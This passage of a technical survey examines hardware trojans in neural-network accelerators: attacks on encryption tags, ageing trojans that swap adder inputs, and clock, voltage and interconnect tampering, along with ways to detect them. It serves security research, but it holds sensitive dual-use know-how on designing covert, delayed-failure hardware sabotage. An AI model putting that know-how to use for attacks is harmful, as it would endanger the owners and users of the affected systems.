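Larger blocks can also waste traffic, because the chip has to fetch a whole block to check any part of it. For example, one layer might write a 6 × 6 feature map as three vertical strips of 12 values, each with its own tag, and the next layer might read it as four 3 × 3 squares. Every square overlaps two strips, so the chip fetches 24 values to use 9. For all four squares, it fetches 96 values instead of 36.

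*SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that chooses the blocks and the order of computation together. Protected accelerators ran up to 33.2% faster with its schedules than with schedules that ignored the overhead of encryption. Encryption engines also take up space on the chip. Three fast ones on Eyeriss, a small research accelerator, would need about 35% as many logic gates as the accelerator itself.

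Newer work has reduced the overhead further. Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, report an average performance improvement of 50.2% and 91.2% less tag traffic than earlier methods. Compared with the kind of scheduling *SecureLoop* uses, latency fell by only 21.3% on AlexNet but by 80.8% on MobileNetV2. These results also come from simulations. In this design, the chip starts computing before it has finished checking the data. It compares the merged tag at the end of the layer and discards the layer's results if the tag is wrong.

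### Which trojans encryption covers

All three designs rely on everything on the accelerator chip being trustworthy, so none is meant to stop a trojan there. Whether they would help against one depends on which side of the encryption engine the trojan is on. The engine computes a valid tag for whatever number it receives. If a faulty MAC unit produces −629 instead of 11, the engine encrypts −629, and the tag matches when the chip reads that number back.

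| Where the attacker changes the data | Would the tag reveal it? |
|---|---|
| In the DRAM or on the bus | Yes |
| In a memory controller that receives data already encrypted | Yes |
| In a memory controller that handles data before encryption or after decryption | No |
| In the encryption engine | Not reliably |
| In the buffers, MAC units, activation circuits or final comparison | No |

The engine's position relative to the controller therefore matters. If the engine sits between the controller and the on-chip buffers, the Memory Trojan handles only encrypted data, so it can't recognize the fractal, and any activation it zeroes will fail the check. If the same supplier provides the controller and the engine as one block, the engine may give the buyer no protection against a trojan in that block. Position also matters for the weight-replacing trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, which acts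 just before the weights reach on-chip memory. Encryption would expose it only if the chip checked and decrypted the weights after that point.

A failed check doesn't restore the data. If a payload kept corrupting encrypted writes, the accelerator would be unable to finish any inference. The owner would lose the service but would know that something was wrong.

Encryption also leaves the addresses visible. Zhao and colleagues suggest oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which addresses a program really uses, but they consider it impractical for accelerators because it adds so many memory accesses. Lee and colleagues list methods with less overhead, such as shuffling accesses around layer boundaries, splitting layers into smaller ones and adding dummy requests. These could confuse a trojan that has to find the image in the traffic, but would do nothing against one that zeroes writes at random.

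### Cheaper checks on weights

Some designs use simple checksums instead of cryptographic tags. Lee and colleagues describe one that stores the sum of each row of weights. For the weights 4, −6 and 1, the sum is −1. If a payload zeroes the first weight, the sum becomes −5 and the chip detects the error. Another design uses the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s in the other bits is odd or even. This takes no extra memory and hardly affects accuracy.

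Checksums and parity bits can miss errors that cancel. Changing 4 to 5 and −6 to −7 leaves the sum unchanged, and flipping two bits of one weight leaves its parity unchanged. An attacker may also be able to alter the checksum itself. Lee and colleagues cite a remedy that encrypts the weights together with their parity bits, so an attacker can no longer tell which changes would cancel.

Even a plain sum should work well against a trojan that corrupts weights indiscriminately, because random errors rarely cancel exactly in every row. A sum does not protect against the Memory Trojan's payload, which changes only feature maps.

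### Memory in the same package

Some accelerators and GPUs have DRAM stacked in the same package as the processor instead of on separate chips. Lee and colleagues note that this prevents probing and tampering on the bus, and that some GPU security designs therefore trust this memory. Many consumer GPUs and low-power accelerators still use separate DRAM.

This change doesn't hinder a trojan in the memory controller, since the data still passes through the controller. It might even make the trojan harder to detect. Stacked memory moves data much faster, and Lee and colleagues warn that encryption engines able to keep up would take a lot of area and energy. A designer who trusts the memory has good reason to leave these engines out. Without them, the chip would have no tags to reveal what the controller had altered.

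## Can a trojan lower accuracy by changing a circuit's timing or wear?

A trojan's payload can slow a circuit enough that the chip stores a result before the circuit has finished computing it, even though the arithmetic logic is correct.

At each tick of a circuit's clock, or clock edge, memory cells called registers store whatever value is on their input wires. Between two edges, signals have to pass through all the gates between one register and the next. In a timing error, a signal arrives after the edge, so the register stores a wrong value, which the rest of the circuit then uses.

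The high-order bits of a sum are often the last to arrive. A simple adder works from the lowest bit upwards, like a person adding on paper. To add 127 and 1, it computes

01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000.

When an adder computes 127 + 1 in binary, each of the lower seven positions gives 0 and carries a 1 to the next, so the top bit can't change to 1 until the carry has passed through all seven. If the clock edge comes just before the last carry arrives, the lower seven bits have already changed to 0 but the top bit is still 0, and the register stores 0 instead of 128. Timing errors therefore tend to affect the high bits, which do the most harm when they are wrong. Most additions need much shorter carries, so a circuit that is slightly too slow still gets most of its answers right.

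The slowest route through a circuit is its critical path. Designers make the time between clock edges somewhat longer than the critical path needs. This safety margin, called the guard band, is there partly to allow for ageing.

### How transistors wear out

About half of the transistors in a typical digital chip are PMOS transistors, which switch on when their control terminal (the gate) receives a 0. While a PMOS transistor is on, the electric field slowly creates defects where the silicon meets the insulating layer under the gate, and these defects trap charge. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch on, carries less current and switches more slowly. Engineers call this negative-bias temperature instability (NBTI). Heat speeds it up, and part of the damage reverses while the transistor is off. A transistor therefore ages faster if its gate receives a 0 more of the time.

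NBTI happens in every chip and can cause errors without an attacker. In a 2019 study by Liu and Chang, timing errors from ageing in the MAC units and weight buffers gradually lowered a network's accuracy. An attacker can try to make this happen sooner.

### Swapping the inputs of an adder

Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, found a way to do this by rewiring the multipliers inside MAC units. A multiplier contains many full adders, small circuits that add three bits. The order of the three bits doesn't affect the result:

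1 + 1 + 0 = 1 + 0 + 1 = 10 (binary for 2).

In both cases the adder outputs a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1, but its second input is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A PMOS transistor controlled by that input is off in the first case but on, and therefore ageing, in the second. If one of the three input signals is 0 most of the time, moving it to a different input also moves most of the stress to a different transistor.

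Heidary and Joardar assume that a malicious foundry or circuit block supplier swaps inputs so that the stress falls on transistors in the multiplier's slowest paths. The attacker needs the circuit and an estimate of how often each input bit is 0, but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

The trojan adds no gates and has no trigger of any kind. It is always on, because the extra stress begins with the first use, but the wrong answers come years later. The main objection to always-on trojans, that ordinary testing would expose them, doesn't apply here because the outputs of a new chip exactly match those of a golden reference.

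### What the simulation found

Heidary and Joardar simulated the ageing in their results rather than testing aged chips. They modelled multipliers in a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, calculated how much each transistor would age, and used circuit simulation software to find the resulting delays. In an 8-bit array multiplier, which adds its partial results row by row, they rewired every adder on the critical path. The extra delay, beyond that from natural ageing, was 16% of the original delay after one year and 29% after four. In a Wallace tree multiplier, a faster design that adds more of the partial results in parallel, the figures were 29% and 48%.

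Those simulations treated all transistors as identical when new. Heidary and Joardar then ran 50,000 simulations in which the transistors' starting properties and the share of 0s in the inputs varied at random. The extra delay after one year was 13% in the array multiplier and 26% in the Wallace tree, so the effect doesn't depend on identical transistors.

They set the guard band to cover the worst natural ageing over four years. An untampered multiplier would therefore make no timing errors in that time. They then tried all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs on the array multiplier and counted the pairs that took too long after four years. They also simulated two earlier ageing trojans for comparison:

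| Change to the multiplier | Input pairs that are too slow after four years |
|---|---|
| Inputs swapped in all adders | 16% |
| Added circuits that change how long signals stay at 0 | 7% |
| Inputs swapped on the critical path only | 3% |
| Transistors made slower during manufacture | 2% |

Finally, they estimated what these errors would do to a network's accuracy. Accuracy stayed roughly constant for the first years, until the delay exceeded the guard band, and then fell steadily. With 8-bit multipliers and all adders rewired, the average drops after four years were:

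| Type of network | Task | Average accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Classifying photographs | 51 points |
| Graph network | Classifying chemical compounds | 26 points |
| Transformer | Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 14 points |

The largest accuracy drop in any experiment was 64 percentage points. Heidary and Joardar write such drops as percentages but mean percentage points, as when they call a fall from 86% to 56% a 30% drop.

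The averages don't show that transformers resist the attack better. The graph network and the transformer each had only two output classes, so their accuracy could hardly fall below about 50%. Each average also comes from a single model, and the transformer was BERT, a language model from 2018.

Rewiring only the critical path lowered the accuracy of Darknet, one of the convolutional networks, by 40 points, compared with 55 for rewiring every adder. Accuracy fell more with narrower multipliers. With only the critical path rewired, the accuracy of the image classifier VGG11 fell from 82% to 22% with 6-bit multipliers and from 86% to 56% with 16-bit ones.

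The size of these drops is surprising because the multipliers handle only the fraction part of floating-point numbers. A wrong product still has the correct sign and exponent, so it is roughly the right size. In the fault-injection tests with *MRFI*, errors in fraction bits hardly affected accuracy. The ageing trojan probably does more damage because it causes so many errors at once. If 16% of multiplications failed, a neuron that adds up 576 products would receive about 92 wrong ones.

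### How far the result depends on the ageing model and the workload

Heidary and Joardar use a reaction-diffusion model, which describes NBTI as a chemical reaction at the silicon's surface followed by the slow spread of its products. In simplified form, the change in a transistor's threshold voltage (the voltage it needs to switch on) is proportional to

(αt)^λ,

where t is time, α is the share of that time during which the gate receives a 0, and λ is a constant. Two common values for λ are 1/6 and 1/4. Going from one year to four increases the change by 26% with λ = 1/6 and by 41% with λ = 1/4. In the simulated array multiplier, the extra delay grew by 81% over the same period, from 16% to 29%. Delay rises faster than the threshold voltage, which may explain part of the gap, but the four-year results clearly depend on details of the model.

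The swap works by raising α for chosen transistors. In the simplified formula, raising it from 50% to 90% increases the change in threshold voltage by only 10% or 16%. The full model also includes recovery, and a transistor that is almost always on has little time to recover, so it can age considerably more than the simplified formula predicts. There are several competing models of NBTI, and *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* cites a comparison of them. A model with stronger or faster recovery could give quite different results for the same rewiring.

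The simulation also leaves out other kinds of wear, such as damage from fast-moving electrons and the gradual breakdown of the insulating layer. These slow down or destroy transistors in untampered chips too, so including them could make failures happen sooner without making the swap itself more harmful.

The workload determines both α and t. In the 50,000 simulations, Heidary and Joardar drew α at random between 0.1 and 0.9 instead of recording it from a running network. Real activations contain many zeros because of ReLU, which could make a given swap more or less effective. The four years count only time in operation. A server may run around the clock, but a chip powered for one hour a day would take 96 years to reach the same total.

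There is good evidence that swapping inputs can redistribute wear without changing any result, but much weaker evidence that a real accelerator would lose 51 points of accuracy in four years. Measuring rewired and normal multipliers on a test chip that has been aged quickly with heat and high voltage would give a much better estimate.

Wear can also trigger some other payload. *Ingress of threshold voltage triggered hardware trojan* (2020) considers an FPGA trojan that activates when a transistor's threshold voltage has changed enough. The trigger is internal and uses the ageing transistor instead of a counter.

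### Disturbing the clock or the power supply

A clock edge that comes too early has the same effect as a circuit that is too slow. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that used a run-time fault attack, not a trojan, to disturb the clock of an accelerator on an FPGA. Disturbing about 0.1% of the clock cycles lowered accuracy significantly, although the attackers knew nothing about the network. One early edge can affect every MAC unit that shares the clock, which probably explains why disturbing so few cycles was enough.

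*Novel Hardware Trojan Attack on Activation Parameters of FPGA-based DNN Accelerators* (Mukherjee and Chakraborty, 2022), cited by Lee and colleagues, describes a trojan that disturbs the clock and corrupts activations in two accelerators. It doesn't depend on the network's detailed architecture. Lee and colleagues list it among the trojans triggered by a rare input. The fault experiment suggests that the payload doesn't need that trigger, since the disturbances did their damage on ordinary inputs.

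A drop in supply voltage also causes timing errors, because gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Lee and colleagues describe attacks on FPGAs shared by several cloud customers, in which one customer's circuit disturbs the power supply of another customer's accelerator. These attacks need no input trigger, but they don't involve a trojan in the victim's design.

Khan, Nagarajan and Ghosh (2019), in *Hardware Trojans in Emerging Non-Volatile Memories*, designed trojans that tamper with voltages inside a magnetic memory, which stores each bit as a high or low resistance. To read a bit, the memory uses a carefully chosen voltage to compare the cell's resistance with a reference. One payload lowers that voltage by 400 millivolts, more than enough to make the memory read a 1 as a 0. Another disturbs the ground connection, the zero point for all voltages. A disturbance of more than 110 millivolts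 stopped the memory from changing a 0 to a 1, but the memory could still change a 1 to a 0 at 400 millivolts.

If such a memory held a network's weights, both payloads would push bits towards 0. If every 1 in a weight were read as a 0, the weight would become zero, so the effect could resemble that of payloads that zero weights directly.

The trojan activates after someone has written a particular pattern to a particular address 1,956 times. The attacker has to run a program or supply data that produces these writes, so although the trojan doesn't need a special image, it is closer to an input-triggered trojan than to one that activates by itself. Khan and colleagues simulated only the memory circuits, and the effect on a network's accuracy is unknown.

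### Changing the links between processing elements

Many accelerators can change the connections between their processing elements, the small units that each contain a multiplier and an adder. Before running a layer, the accelerator loads a configuration word, a short string of bits that sets switches between the elements. One setting might group the elements for filters of 3 × 3 weights, and another might form larger groups for 5 × 5 filters.

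Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections*, built a trojan that flips one of these switches. Every element still multiplies and adds correctly, but its result may go to the wrong place. For example, if two groups should output 11 and 4, a wrong link can add the first result to the second, so the second group outputs 15. Other wrong links leave some of the products out of a sum.

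The trojan extends a design that Yang, Hou and colleagues (2020) had presented under almost the same title. The 2024 version comes with two alternative triggers. One is a configuration word, so the trojan fires whenever the accelerator uses a certain filter size, regardless of the image. The other is a pattern of bits in the image. The first is an internal trigger and the second is an input trigger. The accelerator ran on an FPGA, with these results:

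| Network | Clean accuracy | Triggered by configuration word | Triggered by 20 bits of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 98.21% | 8.93% | 86.20% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.82% | 10.00% | 72.73% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 90.26% | 10.00% | 78.75% |

The networks' remaining accuracy ranged from 8.93% to 86.20%, figures that the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the loss of accuracy. With the configuration word as the trigger, accuracy dropped by 77 to 89 percentage points, and all three networks did no better than guessing.

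Only 5.42% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images contained the image trigger's 20-bit pattern. If AlexNet's accuracy fell by the full 77 points on those images, its average accuracy would fall by about 4 points, but the measured drop was 14. The accuracy test presumably included images that Hou and colleagues had altered to activate the trojan.

The trojan added 228 LUTs, or 0.27%. Despite its small size, the version triggered by a configuration word would still be easy to detect. VGG networks use only 3 × 3 filters, so a trojan triggered by that setting would act on every image, and testing a single ordinary image with a known correct output would reveal it. It would be harder to find if it were triggered only by a filter size that the tester's networks didn't use.

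Hou and colleagues also designed a detector for this trojan. It sends two signals along paths set by the configuration bits and checks which arrives first, which depends on tiny manufacturing differences. The owner records the results for many settings while the switches are known to be correct. If a trojan later changes a configuration bit, the signals take different paths and some of the results change. In the test with one trojan, between 91% and 98% of the results still matched when the signals passed through the altered section, compared with 100% when they bypassed it. The detector needs 484 LUTs, about twice as many as the trojan.

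### Trojans in analogue in-memory computing

Accelerators that compute inside arrays of resistive memory store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, a measure of how easily current flows through it. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, explain how such an array works. Each incoming activation becomes a voltage V, and a cell with conductance G passes a current of V × G. The cells in a column share a wire, where their currents add up:

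I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃.

Voltages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 volts across conductances of 4, 6 and 1 microsiemens produce currents of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 microamperes, which add up to 3.5 microamperes on the wire. A converter at the end of the column turns this total into a digital number.

Wu and colleagues designed a trojan that diverts the current before it reaches the converter, so the neuron produces no output. Certain patterns of pixels trigger it. The trojan is meant to help an attacker steal the weights. In a simulation, the attacker recovered more than 90% of them by disabling all neurons but one and measuring the chip's power use. The trojan could also lower accuracy, since disabling a neuron removes its contribution to the next layer, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. They cite earlier work by Rajamanikkam and colleagues on trojans that lower the accuracy of such accelerators.

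Other triggers for this kind of hardware don't depend on the image. *Hardware Trojans of Computing-In-Memories* (Huang, Cheng and Li, 2023) proposed a trojan specifically for memory used for computing. According to Lee and colleagues, it activates after repeated accesses to the same address. The design in *ENTT* (Nagarajan, Khan and Ghosh, 2019), which Lee and colleagues cite as their source for the resistance-drift counter, activates the same way. Both are internally triggered, although an attacker who controls the program could cause the repeated accesses deliberately.

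*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of brain-inspired and in-memory hardware, says that researchers have studied trojans in this hardware less than other attacks, and that natural variation, drift and noise in the memory cells can mask a trojan's effects. Two clean analogue chips may give slightly different numbers for the same image, so a tester can't treat every difference from a golden reference as tampering. This makes a small, steady loss of accuracy harder to trace to a trojan in an analogue accelerator than in a digital one.

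### Sensors, margins and tests at full speed

Since a circuit with the ageing trojan computes correctly at first, the most useful defences measure how much time the circuit has left before each clock edge. One common ageing sensor is a ring of gates that switches back and forth more slowly as its transistors age. But a separate ring won't show the extra wear from swapped inputs, which occurs only in the multipliers. A sensor on the multiplier's output is more suitable. It gives a warning when a signal arrives shortly before the clock edge, while the stored result is still correct.

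A wider guard band postpones the errors. To cover the simulated four years of extra ageing, the time between clock edges would have to be up to 29% longer for the 8-bit array multiplier and up to 48% longer for the Wallace tree. This would slow every chip, including those without a trojan. Lowering the clock speed only once a chip shows signs of excessive ageing sacrifices less speed.

Periodic at-speed tests can provide that sign. The owner runs multiplications with known answers at the normal clock speed and checks the results. A test at a lower speed would miss the errors because the signals have more time to arrive. If 3% of input pairs fail, a test of 200 random pairs has a 99.8% chance of including at least one failure. When failures are much rarer, the test should include multiplications that use the slowest paths. The owner can also raise the clock speed step by step until the first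 error appears. If that speed falls faster from year to year than normal ageing would explain, the chip has a problem even though it still works correctly at its normal speed.

Deliberately ageing the chip could reveal the problem sooner. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* cites two studies that used controlled or short-term ageing to expose hardware trojans. *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (2026) cites a method that spreads work evenly over the processing elements. This helps against uneven natural wear but would do less against this trojan if the attacker had rewired every multiplier.

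Lowering the clock speed also helps to identify the cause of wrong answers. If the chip gives correct results at half speed, the errors come from timing, because a payload that flips bits or changes weights would still corrupt the results. This test doesn't distinguish a trojan from ordinary wear. It also doesn't help much if the trojan disturbs the clock itself, because the early clock edges may come just as early at a lower speed. For that case, Lee and colleagues cite a detector, built in a 5-nanometre process, that monitors the clock signal for glitches.

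## Can testing find such a trojan before the chip is used?

Before using a chip, a buyer can test it in four ways: measure a network's accuracy on it, compare the chip's outputs exactly with those of a golden reference, inspect the chip's design, or measure its size, power use and speed. Each method needs something that not every buyer has, and each misses some trojans.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it misses |
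|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Labelled images, and the accuracy of a clean chip | Small drops, and errors that leave the prediction unchanged |
| Exact comparison | A trusted model or chip that computes the same numbers | Payloads that don't act during the test |
| Inspection of the design | The design's source code or netlist | Changes made after the inspected version, and trojans that break none of the rules checked |
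| Physical measurement | Laboratory equipment, and usually a trusted chip | Additions smaller than the differences between clean chips |

An accuracy test also misses payloads that don't act during the test.

### How many images an accuracy test needs

An accuracy test runs labelled images through the chip and counts the wrong predictions. Some batches of images are harder than others, so a small drop in accuracy shows up reliably only in a large batch. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the size. With the usual settings it is

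N = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

Here p₀ is the clean chip's error rate and p₁ is the higher error rate the tester wants to detect. The number 1.645 limits the chance of rejecting a clean chip to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a chip with error rate p₁. The test is one-sided because the tester only cares about extra errors.

If accuracy falls from 92% to 91%, the error rate rises from 0.08 to 0.09, and

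N = ((1.645 × 0.2713 + 0.842 × 0.2862) / 0.01)² ≈ 4,720.

On 4,720 images, a clean chip would make about 378 errors and the trojaned one about 425. The tester would reject any chip with more than about 408. Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of images:

| Accuracy falls from 92% to | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| 82% | 60 |
| 87% | 210 |
| 91% | 4,720 |
| 91.5% | 18,600 |
| 91.9% | 457,000 |

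The formula assumes that the tester knows the clean accuracy exactly. A tester who has to estimate it from a separate batch of images needs about twice as many images in each batch.

Ahmed and colleagues built a trojan whose mildest version lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.90 percentage points. By the same formula, detecting that drop takes about 10,300 images, slightly more than the 10,000 in the dataset's test set.

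### Why one mismatch is enough

A tester can compare the chip's logits with those of a golden reference. If the chip uses integer arithmetic, the two should match in every bit, so a single mismatch proves that something is wrong, with no need to average over many images. The cause may be a manufacturing defect or a design error instead of a trojan. The images need no labels, because the comparison works even where the network's answer is wrong.

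Suppose a payload acts at random with probability p on each inference. The chance that it stays inactive for n inferences is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 1/1,000, then 3,000 inferences give a 95% chance of seeing the payload act at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In general, 3/p inferences give about the same chance. The Input Interception Attack fired on 20 of 1,000 ordinary images, so testing should detect it within about 150 inferences.

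An accuracy test would need far more images. If the random payload makes every affected prediction wrong, it lowers a 92% accuracy by only 0.092 percentage points, and detecting that drop takes about 540,000 labelled images.

A firing counts under this rule only if it changes something the tester compares. If the chip reports only the winning class, and one firing in ten changes that class, the tester needs about 30,000 inferences instead of 3,000.

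The rule also doesn't apply to trojans triggered by a counter, because they don't activate at random. A test misses them if it ends before the counter reaches its trigger value. The tester can keep a longer run manageable by computing the correct logits for a few hundred images once, then running those images in a loop on the finished chip. Repeated images are enough to advance a counter of inferences, but the loop is a poor test for trojans triggered by unusual values, which require varied images.

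The reference must also be independent of the suspected attacker. Two chips from the same dishonest foundry, or two designs from the same altered compiler, may contain the same trojan and produce matching outputs.

### When two clean chips disagree

Bit-for-bit comparison is harder with floating-point numbers because each addition is rounded, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the sum fits in the register.

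A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and how it splits them depends on the chip and the software. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA does not guarantee in its documentation that any routine in cuDNN, its neural network library, will give bit-identical results across chip architectures. Some of the differences come from the hardware itself. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how tensor cores, the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs, round their running sums differently from one generation to the next.

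A GPU can still repeat its results exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation repeats exactly on one setup, from reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on different hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that language models on NVIDIA GPUs were almost always deterministic. Their outputs were identical, even on different physical cards, when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were fixed. The exceptions were some routines for models with integer weights. These routines add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Storing a model in integers therefore doesn't guarantee exact repeatability unless the chip also adds in integers.

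A tester with a trusted card of the same model can therefore still make an exact comparison. Without one, the tester needs software that imitates the GPU's rounding. This is difficult because, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, a tensor core adds and rounds at different points from an ordinary CPU program. Cankaya nevertheless built an emulator that runs entirely on a CPU and predicts every bit of the results from several NVIDIA GPUs, and checked it on a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a 36-layer language model.

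Cankaya built the emulator to check what AI companies say about their computations, but it could also serve as a golden reference. However, some of its tables record real GPUs' outputs for every possible input. If every GPU of that model had an always-on trojan in the measured circuits, the reference would contain the trojan's errors too.

Testers can fall back on accepting small differences. This tolerance still exposes a payload that halves the logits or flips a high bit, but it can miss one whose errors are about as small as the rounding differences.

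### Proving that the circuit obeys a rule

Formal verification doesn't need the trojan to fire. The best example for neural networks is *hardware trojan design and detection with formal verification to deep neural network*, a study for the chip-verification conference DVCon. The researchers designed a digit classifier as a circuit and put five trojans into it. Four replace data on its way to the convolution circuit, and the fifth leaks the weights.

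| Payload | Accuracy on 5,000 digits after the trojan fires |
|---|---|
| None (clean) | 99.64% |
| Replaces one pixel path | 96.96% |
| Replaces half of the pixel paths | 45.42% |
| Replaces all pixel paths | 11.4% |
| Replaces the weight path | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights | 99.64% |

The trigger has two stages. A particular sequence of inputs starts a counter, and after a set number of clock cycles the payload affects every image from then on. The first stage therefore depends on the input, although the researchers count it as a strength that the attack needs no specially generated inputs. They ran random images through a simulation for seven days, and the trojan never fired.

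They then wrote rules by hand and used the commercial tool JasperGold to check the designs against them. One rule requires data to reach the convolution circuit only through the on-chip memory. Another requires weights to leave the network only after passing through the convolution. All five trojaned designs broke a rule. The checks took 0.3 seconds on average, and the tool displayed the illegal path each time.

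The result proves that these circuits contain forbidden connections, but not that a design without them is clean. A payload that altered a weight inside the multiplier would break neither rule, so the tester would need another rule about the arithmetic itself. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they tested a small network.

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) use a more general rule in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, which needs neither a golden reference nor a description of what the circuit should compute. The verification tool gives the same inputs to two copies of the design but can start each copy in any internal state. If the design contains a counter trojan, the tool can start one copy just before the trojan fires and the other with the counter at zero. The copies then behave differently, and the tool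 reports where. Because the tool chooses the starting states, it doesn't have to simulate the count, so a trojan that fires after a million inferences is about as easy to find as one that fires after ten.

The method works for accelerators whose result for one input doesn't depend on earlier or later inputs. Duque Antón and colleagues tried it on 28 encryption circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with trojans inserted. The main rule exposed 27 of the trojans. The researchers found the last one with an additional check for parts of the circuit that the inputs never reach. Each proof took between one and three seconds, and the method raised only two false alarms.

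An image classifier fits the requirement in principle, since one photograph shouldn't affect the result for the next. The engineer would have to tell the tool that both copies contain the same weights, because different weights would produce different answers. Duque Antón and colleagues did not test a neural network accelerator, so it is unknown whether the proofs would stay this fast with thousands of MAC units.

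The method can't find an always-on trojan, because both copies would make the same mistake. It therefore works well alongside exact comparison, which exposes an always-on payload immediately but can miss a trojan triggered by a long counter. Duque Antón and colleagues also excluded three benchmarks with simple triggers that have no memory.

Writing rules for a large accelerator takes a lot of expert work, which language models may reduce. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated workflow to write a threat model and tests for one module of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from NVIDIA. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 requests to other parts of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission. This finding concerns access control, and the study didn't look for trojans.

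### Looking for suspicious gates

A program can also search a netlist for groups of gates that resemble known trojans. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to do this. For each wire, SALTY records the types of the nearby gates and how they connect, then classifies the wire as normal or part of a trojan. It then reclassifies some of the wires it first marked as normal.

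The test used 16 Trust-Hub circuits, none of which is a neural network accelerator. Eight are versions of a small serial-port controller (RS232), and the others come from ISCAS-89, a standard set of test circuits. On average, SALTY found 98.47% of the trojan wires and correctly identified 98.14% of the normal ones.

These averages are hard to apply to an accelerator. The false-alarm rate averaged 3.7% on the serial-port circuits but only 0.06% on the other eight, which are larger. In an accelerator with a million wires, a 3.7% rate would mean 37,000 false alarms and a 0.06% rate would mean 600, while a trojan may consist of a few hundred wires or fewer.

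Mahfuz and colleagues also extracted readable rules from the trained network. The most general rule is that trojan wires tend to lie among connected AND gates, which are typical of a trigger that waits for a rare combination of signals, like the three-wire example at the start. An always-on payload has no trigger, so it would lack this clue. The rule might also cause false alarms in a MAC array, because multipliers contain many AND gates. Nobody has tested either point on SALTY.

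How researchers divide the circuits between training and testing greatly affects detection scores. Trust-Hub often inserts several different trojans into the same original circuit, so a program may recognize the test circuit from its training. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 49,124 gates from 16 circuits. It scored standard learning methods by F1, which is 1 if a program flags every trojan gate and nothing else.

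| What the training data excludes | Random forest, F1 | XGBoost, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gates being tested | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| The whole circuit being tested | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every version of that circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

With every version excluded, the random forest found only 39% of the trojan gates. Mahfuz and colleagues did exclude every version from SALTY's training, so its results don't have this flaw. But they compared three neighbourhood sizes on the test circuits and kept the best. That size found 98.47% of the trojan wires, while a smaller one found 70.45% and a larger one 90.71%. On new circuits, the best size might be different and the results worse.

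Machine learning may not be necessary. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) gives simple rules for the patterns that trojans inserted in the source code leave in a netlist. On the test cases of a 2025 detection contest, the rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 for designs with trojans, beating the machine learning baseline and the top five teams.

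### Measuring power, delay and area

A trojan's extra gates take up space, draw power, and slow down any wire they are connected to. A tester can look for these effects even while the trojan is dormant. This is difficult because transistors vary slightly in manufacture, so no two clean chips are quite alike.

Suppose the power use of clean chips has a standard deviation of 5%, and a trojan adds 0.33%, the average that the DVCon researchers estimated for theirs. The trojan then adds a fifteenth of a standard deviation. Measuring one chip many times averages out instrument noise but not the chip's own deviation. To detect the difference with the same error rates as in the accuracy test, the tester would have to average measurements from about 1,400 chips and know the true average for clean ones. If every chip from the foundry contains the trojan, there may be no clean chips to measure.

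*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) examines how a circuit's power use changes over time instead of its average. The researchers trained a network to predict each power measurement of a clean circuit from the previous 50. Its predictions should be worse on a circuit with a trojan. The data came from an encryption circuit and a serial-port controller on FPGA boards, with trojans occupying 0.29% to 4.46% of the circuit's area.

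In a test that added random noise to measurements of the clean circuits, the method reliably detected deviations of at least 3% of peak power but became unreliable below that. The noise stood in for a trojan, whose power use may follow a more recognizable pattern. Still, 3% is high compared with the power changes caused by the trojans in neural network accelerators. Those of Ahmed and colleagues changed power by less than 1%, and the DVCon trojans by about a third of a percent.

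The main example of power analysis on this kind of chip is a 2026 journal paper by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi on trojans in AI accelerators, cited in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026).

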